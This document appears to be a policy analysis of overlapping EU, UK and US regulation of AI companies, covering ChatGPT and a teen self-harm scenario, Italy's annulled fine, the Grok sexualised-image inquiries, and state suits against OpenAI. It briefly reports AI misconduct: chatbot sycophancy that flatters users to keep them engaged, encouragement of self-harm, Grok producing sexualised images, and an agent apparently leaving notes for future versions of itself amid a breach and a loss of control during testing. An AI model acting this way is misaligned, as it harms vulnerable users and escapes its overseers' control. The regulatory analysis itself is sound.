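Suppose a fifteen-year-old talks to ChatGPT most nights for two months about wanting to hurt herself, and its replies gradually make her worse. OpenAI has to address this risk under the DSA, the AI Act and the GDPR, and each law requires different work.

| | DSA | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the assessment | The service, as people in the EU use it | The model, in any product | The handling of her data |
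| When the harm counts | When it is an actual or foreseeable effect on minors or mental well-being | When it stems from the model's capabilities and could spread widely | When the data handling puts her rights at risk |
| Timing | Yearly, and before major new functions | Before release, then updates | Before the handling of data begins |
| Readers | Commission, Irish media regulator, auditors, eventually the public | AI Office | Irish Data Protection Commission |

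The DSA fits these conversations best. Its list of risks covers minors and "serious negative consequences" for mental well-being, and its examples of countermeasures include age verification, parental controls and tools that help minors get support. But if the narrow reading of the designation is right, these conversations could fall outside the DSA's strict tier.

Under the AI Act the harm has to be systemic. One girl's crisis doesn't meet that test, but a tendency to encourage self-harm across millions of conversations might, through its effects on public health or as a form of harmful manipulation. If a user dies or suffers serious harm to her health, OpenAI may also have to report a serious incident to the AI Office.

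Under the GDPR, what a fifteen-year-old tells ChatGPT about her health is health data, which gets special protection, and it is also a child's data. OpenAI needs a legal ground to store it, train on it or let anyone read it. OpenAI can also breach the GDPR by having no reliable way to know her age, which was one of Italy's charges against the company.

OpenAI can reuse much of its evidence across all three, including tests of how the model responds to talk of self-harm, statistics on how often its age estimates are wrong, and the log of past incidents. Gathering that evidence is probably most of the work, since it takes clinicians and engineers, although no company has published figures. OpenAI also needs to build a parental control only once.

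The analysis is harder to share between the two assessments. The DSA requires OpenAI to consider regional and linguistic differences, so it can't rely on English tests alone if the model responds worse to a suicidal teenager in Hungarian. For the AI Act, OpenAI has to consider the same model inside other companies' products, which don't have ChatGPT's parental controls. A safeguard that removes most of the risk in the DSA assessment may therefore do little to reduce it in the AI Act one.

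Data protection causes the most difficulty, because a good safeguard under the DSA can be a problem under the GDPR. To detect that a child is in danger, OpenAI has to scan what the child writes, which means processing sensitive data and perhaps showing it to a reviewer or a parent. The GDPR requires a separate justification and assessment for this. A company can usually satisfy both laws with a less intrusive design, but that design is somewhat less accurate and takes a lot of coordination.

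The advertising rules that apply to ChatGPT can depend on its category under the DSA. PPC Land lists a ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling among the rules that now matter. The DSA applies that ban to online platforms, which it treats separately from search engines, so the ban probably doesn't bind ChatGPT under its present designation. OpenAI would still have to cover the issue in its risk assessment.

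Lawmakers foresaw some of the duplication. For models inside a designated platform or search engine, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a company which manages its risks under the DSA has met the matching AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. This could spare OpenAI a second full analysis of the risks to our teenager. The presumption wouldn't cover biological weapons or models that escape control, and a recital carries less legal weight than an article, so a cautious legal team would probably write both analyses anyway.

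Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* argues that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act and that in-house lawyers will have substantive work sorting out the overlaps. Law firms sell help with this work, but the claim holds in the example. OpenAI can probably use one body of evidence and one set of safeguards, but it needs three written analyses.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

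Of the EU laws that apply to ChatGPT, the GDPR has the longest enforcement record, nearly all of it from one country. OpenAI had no base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority under the GDPR's one-stop shop, and every national data protection authority could act against it at the same time.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, on conditions that included an information campaign in the Italian media.

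The investigation went on, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, the first fine on generative AI under the GDPR, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported. The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) sets out the charges. According to the Garante, OpenAI had not:

- notified it of the March 2023 breach;
- shown that it had identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it started;
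- explained its use of data properly in its privacy policy;
- put in place a way to verify users' ages;
- run the information campaign.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole order, without deciding whether any of the charges were true. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's EU base. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier and imposed the fine more than eight months later. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland when the commission recognised the subsidiary.

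It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the company's new lead authority unless an authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante replied that this applies only to continuing breaches, and that OpenAI's had ended by February 2024. The court disagreed, partly because the opinion refers to "mainly" continuing breaches, which leaves room for others. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) stresses a more practical reason, which is that if jurisdiction depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew who was entitled to judge them.

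*Establish, Then Escape*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of a "launch-period enforcement gap". A company could launch without an EU base, break the rules while it grows, and then settle in a country of its choice before any authority finishes its work. The size of this gap depends on the Irish regulator. ADVANT Nctm expects it to take up the charges, which the judgment leaves intact, but critics doubt that it will be quick. The privacy group noyb complains that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies, though billions of euros in fines were still under appeal, so the figure may reflect slow courts more than a timid regulator. In 2025 Ireland imposed a single fine of about €530 million on TikTok.

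OpenAI ultimately paid no fine, but over three years it temporarily lost access to Italian users, answered two rounds of questions, wrote a defence, attended a hearing and litigated ten grounds of appeal. It also had to post a guarantee for the full €15 million while the court considered the case. It may now have to argue about training data and age checks again in Dublin.

The one-stop shop did, however, reduce the number of parallel investigations. Other national authorities that had been investigating OpenAI passed their files to Ireland after February 2024, and only Italy continued to a decision. The GDPR has a working rule for deciding which regulator leads, but no comparable rule exists for when the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act all apply to one feature.

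### Whether the Digital Markets Act comes next

The DMA's list of regulated services includes search engines but not generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think a gatekeeper designation for OpenAI "no longer looks far-fetched", as long as the company meets the thresholds.

The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion, or has €7.5 billion in yearly EU sales, and runs a listed service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. OpenAI is worth far more than €75 billion, but it must also have had the users for three financial years in a row. ChatGPT search only passed 45 million in 2025, so the presumption can't apply before the end of 2027. The Commission could designate OpenAI sooner through a market investigation, but that takes time and could lead to a court case. The Commission would also have to treat ChatGPT as a search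 engine under the DMA, which the DSA decision doesn't require it to do.

So far, the DMA has given OpenAI more potential benefits than obligations. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals, and chatbots with search functions can qualify if they meet the DMA's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. But a strong case for receiving Google's data would make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that ChatGPT isn't a search engine.

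### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, was meant to simplify these rules. Its best-known change postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applicants or assessing borrowers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported that month.

This matters less to frontier developers than the publicity suggests, because high-risk duties fall mainly on the company that supplies the finished hiring or lending tool, which is often a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic. The developers gain time if they sell such tools themselves, and they may gain some sales from customers who would otherwise have hesitated.

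The Omnibus also affects them directly by giving the AI Office exclusive supervision of certain AI systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT. Without this change, authorities in 27 countries could each have checked whether ChatGPT follows the AI Act's rules for finished systems, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Now OpenAI should have one supervisor under the Act for both the model and the chatbot. This spares OpenAI work, but mostly work that national authorities had not yet begun to demand. The change does not affect the DSA or the GDPR, so the example of the teenager would still require three analyses.

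The proposal that would help frontier developers most is the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR. It would make it clearer that a company can rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, without asking everyone for consent. This bears directly on Italy's charge about the legal basis for training. In June 2026, ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome of the reform as open.

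Defenders of simplification argue that the EU had adopted rules faster than companies could follow them, and that high-risk duties made little sense before the technical standards were ready. They often cite Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who said in September 2025 that the GDPR had raised data costs for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. Even if correct, that figure is about European firms in general and doesn't measure what the GDPR costs OpenAI, an American company that must follow it for European users.

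Digital rights groups such as noyb and EDRi criticised the package as disguised deregulation. Their objection to the delay is reasonable, because people rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will wait longer for protection, while frontier developers gain little from the delay. Their case on supervision is weaker, because one competent authority can check ChatGPT as well as 27 can if it has enough staff. However, the AI Office was already short of staff before the Omnibus gave it more work.

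## Grok's sexualised images and the investigations that followed

OpenAI's overlapping EU duties have so far produced mostly paperwork, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has faced parallel investigations. Around New Year 2026, people used its chatbot Grok to post large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X. Within about six weeks, authorities in a dozen countries and the European Commission were asking questions. Because they were all looking at the same events, the case is a good test of how much parallel investigations repeat one another.

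xAI bought X in March 2025, so the two belong to one group. Regulators still treat them as separate companies, and in Britain that decided what the main inquiry could cover.

### What happened, and who counted

In late December 2025, X users could tell Grok in a few words how to alter someone else's photograph, and it would post the result publicly. Many users told it to undress people. Some of the pictures showed children in sexualised positions (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). On 3 January, Reuters reported a "flood" of nearly nude images (cited in Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*).

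AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, was one of two organisations that tried to measure the scale of Grok's sexualised images. It collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and used Google's Gemini model to classify the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, Computer Weekly reported.

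The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It estimated that Grok generated more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including over 23,000 that appeared to depict children (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). CCDH extrapolated these figures from a random sample of 20,000 out of roughly 4.6 million images. The estimate for children therefore rests on about a hundred images, and sampling error alone could make it too high or too low by four or five thousand.

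Neither organisation determined how many of the images were illegal. Some of the people in bikinis may have asked for the picture or may not exist, and it is hard to judge from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which goes further than CCDH's findings. Australia's online safety regulator reviewed some early reports for possible child exploitation, and none had met the legal threshold by early January. Still, if only 1% of CCDH's three million images were unlawful, that would be 30,000 in under two weeks.

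xAI had few people in place to prevent this. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. One estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

### What X changed, and under which pressure

Around 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). Shortly before that announcement, Musk had said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and blamed any exceptions on "adversarial hacking".

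The second fix was incomplete. It relied partly on geo-blocking, which switches a function off in particular countries, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). It reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant inside X. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Guardian journalists then used Grok's standalone app to turn photographs of fully clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis, and X let them post the results, according to Diciu, a reporter for the British radio station LBC. Reuters also obtained sexualised images from Grok after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

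Too much happened in the days before X's announcement on 14 January to credit it to whichever authority acted last. India sent X a formal notice on 3 January. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, demanded an explanation by 9 January, about when the first restriction came. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. Three US senators wrote to Apple and Google, asking them to enforce app-store terms that seemed to ban such material. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and California's governor called for another on the day of the announcement. X has not explained which of these prompted the announcement, and the threat of removal from the app stores may have mattered as much as any regulator's action.

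### The inquiries

The list below leaves out Australia, whose regulator sent X a request for information, and France, where the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed a criminal investigation on 2 January. All dates are in 2026. The last column gives the date of each position, so an inquiry with an early date may well still be open.

| Authority | Law | Opened | Question | Latest reported position |
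|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | DSA | 26 January | Did X assess and reduce the risks before adding Grok's functions in the EU? | Open (3 December) |
| Ofcom, UK | Online Safety Act | 12 January | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and remove it quickly? | Open, with a narrower scope (14 October) |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | UK data protection law | 3 February | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build safeguards into Grok? | Investigating (February) |
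| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | 17 February | Did X handle Europeans' personal data lawfully when Grok made the images? | Investigating (February) |
| Attorney general, California | State law | 14 January | Did xAI break state law by letting users make such images? | Investigating (January) |
| Privacy Commissioner, Canada | Federal privacy law | 15 January, as an extension of an earlier inquiry | Did X and xAI have valid consent to use people's data? | Investigating (January) |
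| Consumer agency, data protection authority and federal prosecutors, Brazil | Consumer and data protection law | January | Will xAI stop Grok making fake sexualised images? | 30-day deadline (January) |
| Ministry of Electronics and IT, India | Information Technology Act and 2021 rules | 3 January | Did X take the care the law demands of platforms? | Dissatisfied with X's reply (January) |
| Cabinet Office, Japan | Informal request | 16 January | What safeguards will X add? | Waiting for improvements (January) |
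| Communications ministry, Indonesia | Rules for electronic service providers | 10 January (block) | Does Grok meet technical and legal conditions? | Lifted its block, with conditions (1 February) |
| Communications regulator, Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act | 11 January (block) | Has X added effective safeguards? | Lifted its block (January) |
| Cybercrime agency, Philippines | Cybercrime law | Mid-January (block) | Has xAI made Grok safe enough? | Lifted its block (January) |

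### Which questions are the same

The European Commission and Ofcom are asking X almost the same question. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the Commission's inquiry into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions, including the spread of illegal content. Ofcom is investigating whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content and then acted on the risks. The two laws cover different populations and differ in their details, but the investigations duplicate work because X's engineers have to reconstruct the same decisions for both.

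X could have answered much of both inquiries with one good risk assessment from 2025, but it seems to have had none to send to the EU. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the DSA mentions Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the network. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", the same phrase that could bring all of ChatGPT under the DSA. X may argue that Grok is a separate product, but if Vergnolle is right, some of X's present burden comes from work it should have done earlier.

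The British and Irish data protection inquiries overlap even more. They examine the same conduct under nearly the same rules, because the UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU. Before Brexit, one lead authority could have handled the matter for both countries under the GDPR's one-stop shop. Canada's privacy commissioner is examining a related question, but under a law that relies more heavily on consent.

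The difference between a media regulator and a data protection authority is larger. If a stranger has Grok undress a woman in a holiday photograph, Ofcom examines what X did to stop other users from seeing the picture and how fast X took it down after she complained. The ICO examines whether X and xAI had a lawful basis for processing her photograph and what safeguards they built into Grok. If the stranger makes the picture in the standalone app and never posts it, the ICO can still investigate, but Ofcom probably can't.

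Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of limits in the Online Safety Act. The Act covers services where users share things with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, doesn't search the web and can't make pornography. Ofcom kept demanding answers from xAI about the much narrower question of whether the app needed age checks for pornographic material. xAI, which had built the image generator, was therefore partly out of Ofcom's reach, while X faced questions from two regulators about the same risk assessment.

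The Asian authorities mostly wanted changes to the product. Indonesia also told Grok's operator to register as an electronic service provider. India demanded a report on what X had done, and X said it had blocked over 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Indian officials thought this did little to address the underlying failures and warned that X could lose its legal protection for what users post. X's answer to India is of little use to Ofcom or the Commission, which need figures for their own users and an explanation of how the safeguards worked.

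### What the regulators shared

Regulators cooperated most closely within a single legal system, which spares X work. Ireland's media regulator helped the Commission prepare its case and formally joined the investigation, according to IT-Online, so X doesn't face a separate Irish inquiry under the DSA. In Brazil, three authorities issued a joint statement with a single deadline.

Ofcom and the ICO kept in close contact, but they opened separate investigations because they enforce different laws. Regulators coordinated much less across borders. Ofcom belongs to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, a forum that Ireland's media regulator chaired at the time. When Jahangir asked the network's members about Grok, they disclosed no details of any joint work. An Ofcom spokesperson said that national frameworks and limits on sharing information shape how far members can cooperate. South Korea's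 regulator had earlier suggested that the network might eventually run joint investigations, but the network currently has no power to do so.

Each authority therefore had to gather evidence for itself. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened its case, and sent more later. X risks a fine if an answer is late, incomplete or wrong. The Commission can use its own powers under the DSA to gather evidence. The ICO has to ask about the personal data involved and how xAI developed Grok. X can at least reuse its account of how the feature worked and when it changed.

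The regulators needed to ask for information. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told members of parliament that nobody at Ofcom knew what Grok had done "until we got into the investigation", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Outside researchers could count the images on X, but they couldn't see which safeguards xAI had considered or who had decided to launch without them.

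### Weeks in Asia, months in Europe

Malaysia restored access to Grok within two weeks, after X added safety measures that satisfied the Malaysian regulator. The Philippines restored access in about a week and Indonesia in about three. Ofcom's investigation, by contrast, has been open for almost eleven months, and the Commission's for more than ten.

These numbers overstate the advantage of blocking. A government that blocks a service only has to decide that the service is unsafe now, and can lift the block when the company promises improvements. Ofcom and the Commission have to establish whether X broke the law in the past, let X respond, and write a decision that will survive an appeal. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to cut off a site, but it said in February that the law sets a high bar for this and that such an order could harm freedom of expression. A block also takes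 the whole product away from everyone, including people who use it only for harmless tasks such as homework.

Users in Europe got the main benefit without waiting for a decision, because X changed the product in the first two weeks of January. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, reports that Ofcom called the change a "welcome development" on 15 January and kept investigating. The remaining reasons to investigate are mostly to establish responsibility for what happened and to get the next company to check before it launches. These are good reasons, but they weaken with each month that passes. By the time a decision arrives, xAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

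The two approaches burdened xAI differently. It briefly lost access to users in Asia, while its lawyers and engineers are still answering questions in Europe, where it kept its users.

### Ofcom's October update

Ofcom narrowed its case against X on 14 October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check, but only under specific conditions. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation, and X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

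Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful material, without deciding it, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. This includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, the categories at issue in the Grok affair. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding. If it does, X can respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

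Nine months of work had produced one repaired age check and left fewer questions open. The repair benefits children in Britain, and X made it without a fine or a court order. But the case also shows how an inquiry can grow beyond the event that caused it, since a company that hands over its records on one problem may have to explain another.

### The court ruling on Ofcom's data demands

X has also complained in court about the burden of Ofcom's requests, in a case that did not concern Grok. In February 2026, Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X notices demanding detailed figures on content moderation, including how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful material. All three sued. In a witness statement, X called its notice the "most burdensome information request" it had received from any regulator anywhere (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge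 Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). Meta complained of "wide-ranging and granular" questions about seven of its services, and TikTok argued that Ofcom had bypassed a separate monitoring regime with its own safeguards. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new law was working and that it had already narrowed the request.

X said that complying with the request would cost it millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Companies rarely estimate the cost of a single request, so the figure is useful, but X gave it while trying to have the request thrown out.

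The High Court dismissed the case on 30 October. *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) described it as the first legal test of Ofcom's power to issue such requests. The companies had failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. X may well spend millions on complying, and the court can still find that cost proportionate to the aim of learning how many people see harmful posts on a very large network.

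The ruling makes it harder for X to resist Ofcom's questions about Grok on grounds of cost, because those questions concern a specific suspected breach and so have a clearer purpose than requests for general statistics. Ofcom's rules forced the companies to gather data, but they chose to fight the notices, and the lawsuits add to their legal spending. Cheshire told the committee in October that Ofcom had two lawyers in court that week against 50 for Meta, TikTok and X.

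### X's earlier fine under the DSA

On 5 December 2025, before the Grok affair, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It penalised X for a blue "verified" badge that anyone could buy, a deficient advertising repository, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, according to *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した* on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that cites the Commission's announcement. The decision did not concern Grok, so the €120 million shouldn't count as a cost of the image scandal.

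X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. It also proposed a plan to fix the violations, and the Commission approved the plan on 15 July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). A company may do both to avoid further penalties while still disputing the first one.

The fine came two years after the Commission opened its original proceedings against X in December 2023. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. It may come sooner, because the Commission has called the Grok investigation a priority and the facts are easier to grasp than the design of an advertising archive. But the Commission has also extended the 2023 proceedings to cover X's recommender systems, which choose the posts people see and which X is moving to Grok, so it now has two cases involving Grok to work through. The order to preserve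 documents expires at the end of December unless the Commission extends it.

### The new ban, and whether the EU needed it

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus.

Vergnolle doubts that more law was the solution, because the DSA already required X to identify and reduce the risks of Grok. She says xAI had either removed Grok's guardrails or never built them. She sees little hope for the Commission's handling of disinformation or addictive design if it can't impose consequences in a case about images of children, where hardly anyone disputes that the content is illegal. She also notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less.

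For images on X, she is probably right. The DSA covered how they spread, the GDPR covered the use of people's photographs, and the Commission had full powers under the DSA throughout. No gap in the law explains why ten months have passed without a decision.

Her argument is weaker for the tools themselves. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to very large services, and a small app that only undresses people in pictures will never be one. The DSA's duties for X also don't obviously cover a picture that someone makes in Grok's standalone app and texts to a classmate. Britain's Online Safety Act left a similar gap, which Britain partly closed by making it a crime from 6 February to create or request such an image of someone without their consent. If the tool itself is banned, a regulator can act without first showing that a large platform managed its risks badly.

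The ban adds another law that applies to a single event. If Grok produced the same images in the EU again, the Commission could pursue X under the DSA for spreading them, while the AI Office could pursue xAI under the AI Act for offering the tool. Ireland's Data Protection Commission could ask both companies about the photographs.

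## The state attorneys general's investigation of OpenAI

American attorneys general rarely need a new law to act against AI developers, whereas the EU wrote a new ban after the Grok scandal. California opened its inquiry into xAI under existing state law, and in June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general used similarly broad powers to demand documents from OpenAI. By the end of November, at least ten states had sued OpenAI, and Alabama had sent it a separate subpoena.

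### Enforcement without an AI statute

Every US state bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The details vary, but a practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. Many states also use the FTC's test for unfairness, which a practice fails if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. These tests apply to chatbot companies too. The privacy group EPIC wrote that "no law has an AI exemption" in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

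An investigation usually starts with a letter or a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents and answers. An attorney general can normally issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, and a company that thinks it goes too far can negotiate or ask a court to narrow it. When many states want the same information, they often form a coalition in which a few lead states do most of the work. The states eventually drop the matter, settle or sue. A settlement is usually a court order that requires the company to make a payment and to do or stop doing certain things for some years. If the company breaks the order, the states can seek penalties without proving their original case.

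The size of a penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its suit against OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 Floridians and counted each person as one violation, the maximum would be $1 billion.

Kentucky was the first state to use these powers against a chatbot company. In January 2026 it sued Character.AI, which lets people build and talk to fictional characters, alleging that the company led children to self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own statutes.

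Deception law punishes broken promises more readily than missing ones, which gives AI developers a reason to promise less about safety. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October accuse it of putting up a façade of safety. Their evidence includes its nonprofit status, a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings of its app (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The incentive to promise less is weaker where states can also sue over unfairness or defective products, since a company can't avoid those claims by saying nothing.

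### The subpoena of 12 June

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with the coalition's subpoena on 12 June 2026. It demanded documents about advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and older people, deep learning models, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and company policies, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Colorado was also among the states leading the investigation, according to the New York Times, as cited in the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

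Most of the subpoena's subjects fit a single suspicion, that OpenAI may have a financial reason to tolerate a model that flatters a lonely teenager or a confused pensioner, because flattery keeps people talking to ChatGPT and longer conversations earn the company more. To test that, investigators would need the retention figures, the advertising plans, the records on sycophancy and whatever OpenAI knows about its youngest and oldest users. The states that sued in October allege roughly the same thing, but Tom's Hardware described the subpoena as a step to gather information rather than an accusation.

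The reported figure of 42 states is probably too high. TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety* attributed it to the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the subpoena and linked the coalition to an earlier letter from 42 attorneys general to OpenAI and its competitors. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* lists the letter's 42 signatories, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. If the June coalition has the same members, it includes only 38 states, and California and Texas are not among them.

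In their earlier letter, from December 2025, the attorneys general urged more than a dozen companies to add safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers. They also warned developers that they might be legally accountable for their products' outputs, for example if a chatbot encouraged someone to commit a crime. OpenAI therefore had about six months' notice of the main concerns, though a company can't easily start collecting documents for a subpoena it hasn't seen.

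### Who else wants the same documents

The table lists the June subpoena alongside other actions against OpenAI. The last column is inferred from the subjects that press reports and public filings mention, so it can't show whether two authorities want the same email.

| Who acted | What they did | Main subject | Overlap with the June subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Investigative demand, July 2023 | Claims about the products, accuracy, personal data | Advertising and consumer data |
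| FTC | Orders to makers of companion chatbots, September 2025 | Effects on children | Minors and engagement |
| Florida | Suit, 1 June 2026 | Safety claims, harm to users, children's data | Nearly everything |
| 15 attorneys general | Letter demanding preservation of records, 3 August 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | Some company policies |
| Alabama | Subpoena, 20 August 2026 | The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents | Some company policies |
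| Eight states | Separate suits, 14 October 2026 | Safety claims, children, data, sycophancy, runaway agents | Nearly everything |
| California | Suit, 16 November 2026 | Loss of control during testing | Some company policies |
| Private plaintiffs | Suits in California state and federal courts | Deaths and other harm, children's data | Minors, sycophancy, data |

In 2023 the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the law. Its 2025 orders went to seven companies, including OpenAI, under a power that it uses to study an industry, though it can act on what it learns. OpenAI should be able to reuse much of its FTC work for the states, especially its old advertisements and public statements. But documents from 2023 don't cover the advertising business that OpenAI has built since.

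Florida's complaint overlaps most with the June subpoena, which came eleven days later. Four of the complaint's ten counts allege deceptive or unfair practices, and the rest cover negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The product liability counts could matter most because they may not require a state to show that OpenAI misled anyone. In April, Florida also opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. A criminal case requires a higher standard of proof, and people who face possible charges have good reasons to say little in the civil case.

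Texas signed the August letter about Hugging Face but was not among the states that sued in October.

The October suits came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical, but the states filed in eight separate courts. They accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that ChatGPT was safe, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite examples that include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and delusions, and poor tax advice. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

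OpenAI can adapt one defence to eight nearly identical complaints, which saves work. But courts in different states have no way to merge their cases into one proceeding, so the company still faces eight judges, eight timetables and eight versions of state law. Florida's case adds a ninth of each. Private suits in California are easier to manage because the state's courts have brought many of them together in one coordinated proceeding. The nonprofit Tech Justice Law filed four more cases on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones, and expects the new cases to join that proceeding.

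### The Hugging Face inquiries

The attorneys general also took up the July breach of Hugging Face. On 3 August, fifteen of them wrote to Sam Altman and told OpenAI to keep eleven categories of records (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). These include records about the breach and notes that one agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them in a controlled and responsible way.

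That last demand is in tension with the EU AI Act, which requires OpenAI to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities. A developer can hardly measure how well a model hacks without letting it try. OpenAI could meet both demands by testing in a better-sealed environment, but the attorneys general did not say how well sealed it would have to be.

Alabama followed with a subpoena on 20 August. Six of its sixteen requests copy the August letter almost word for word, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. If OpenAI had already sorted its files by the letter's categories, it had done part of the work for those six. Other requests are broader than the letter's. One is for the name of every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test.

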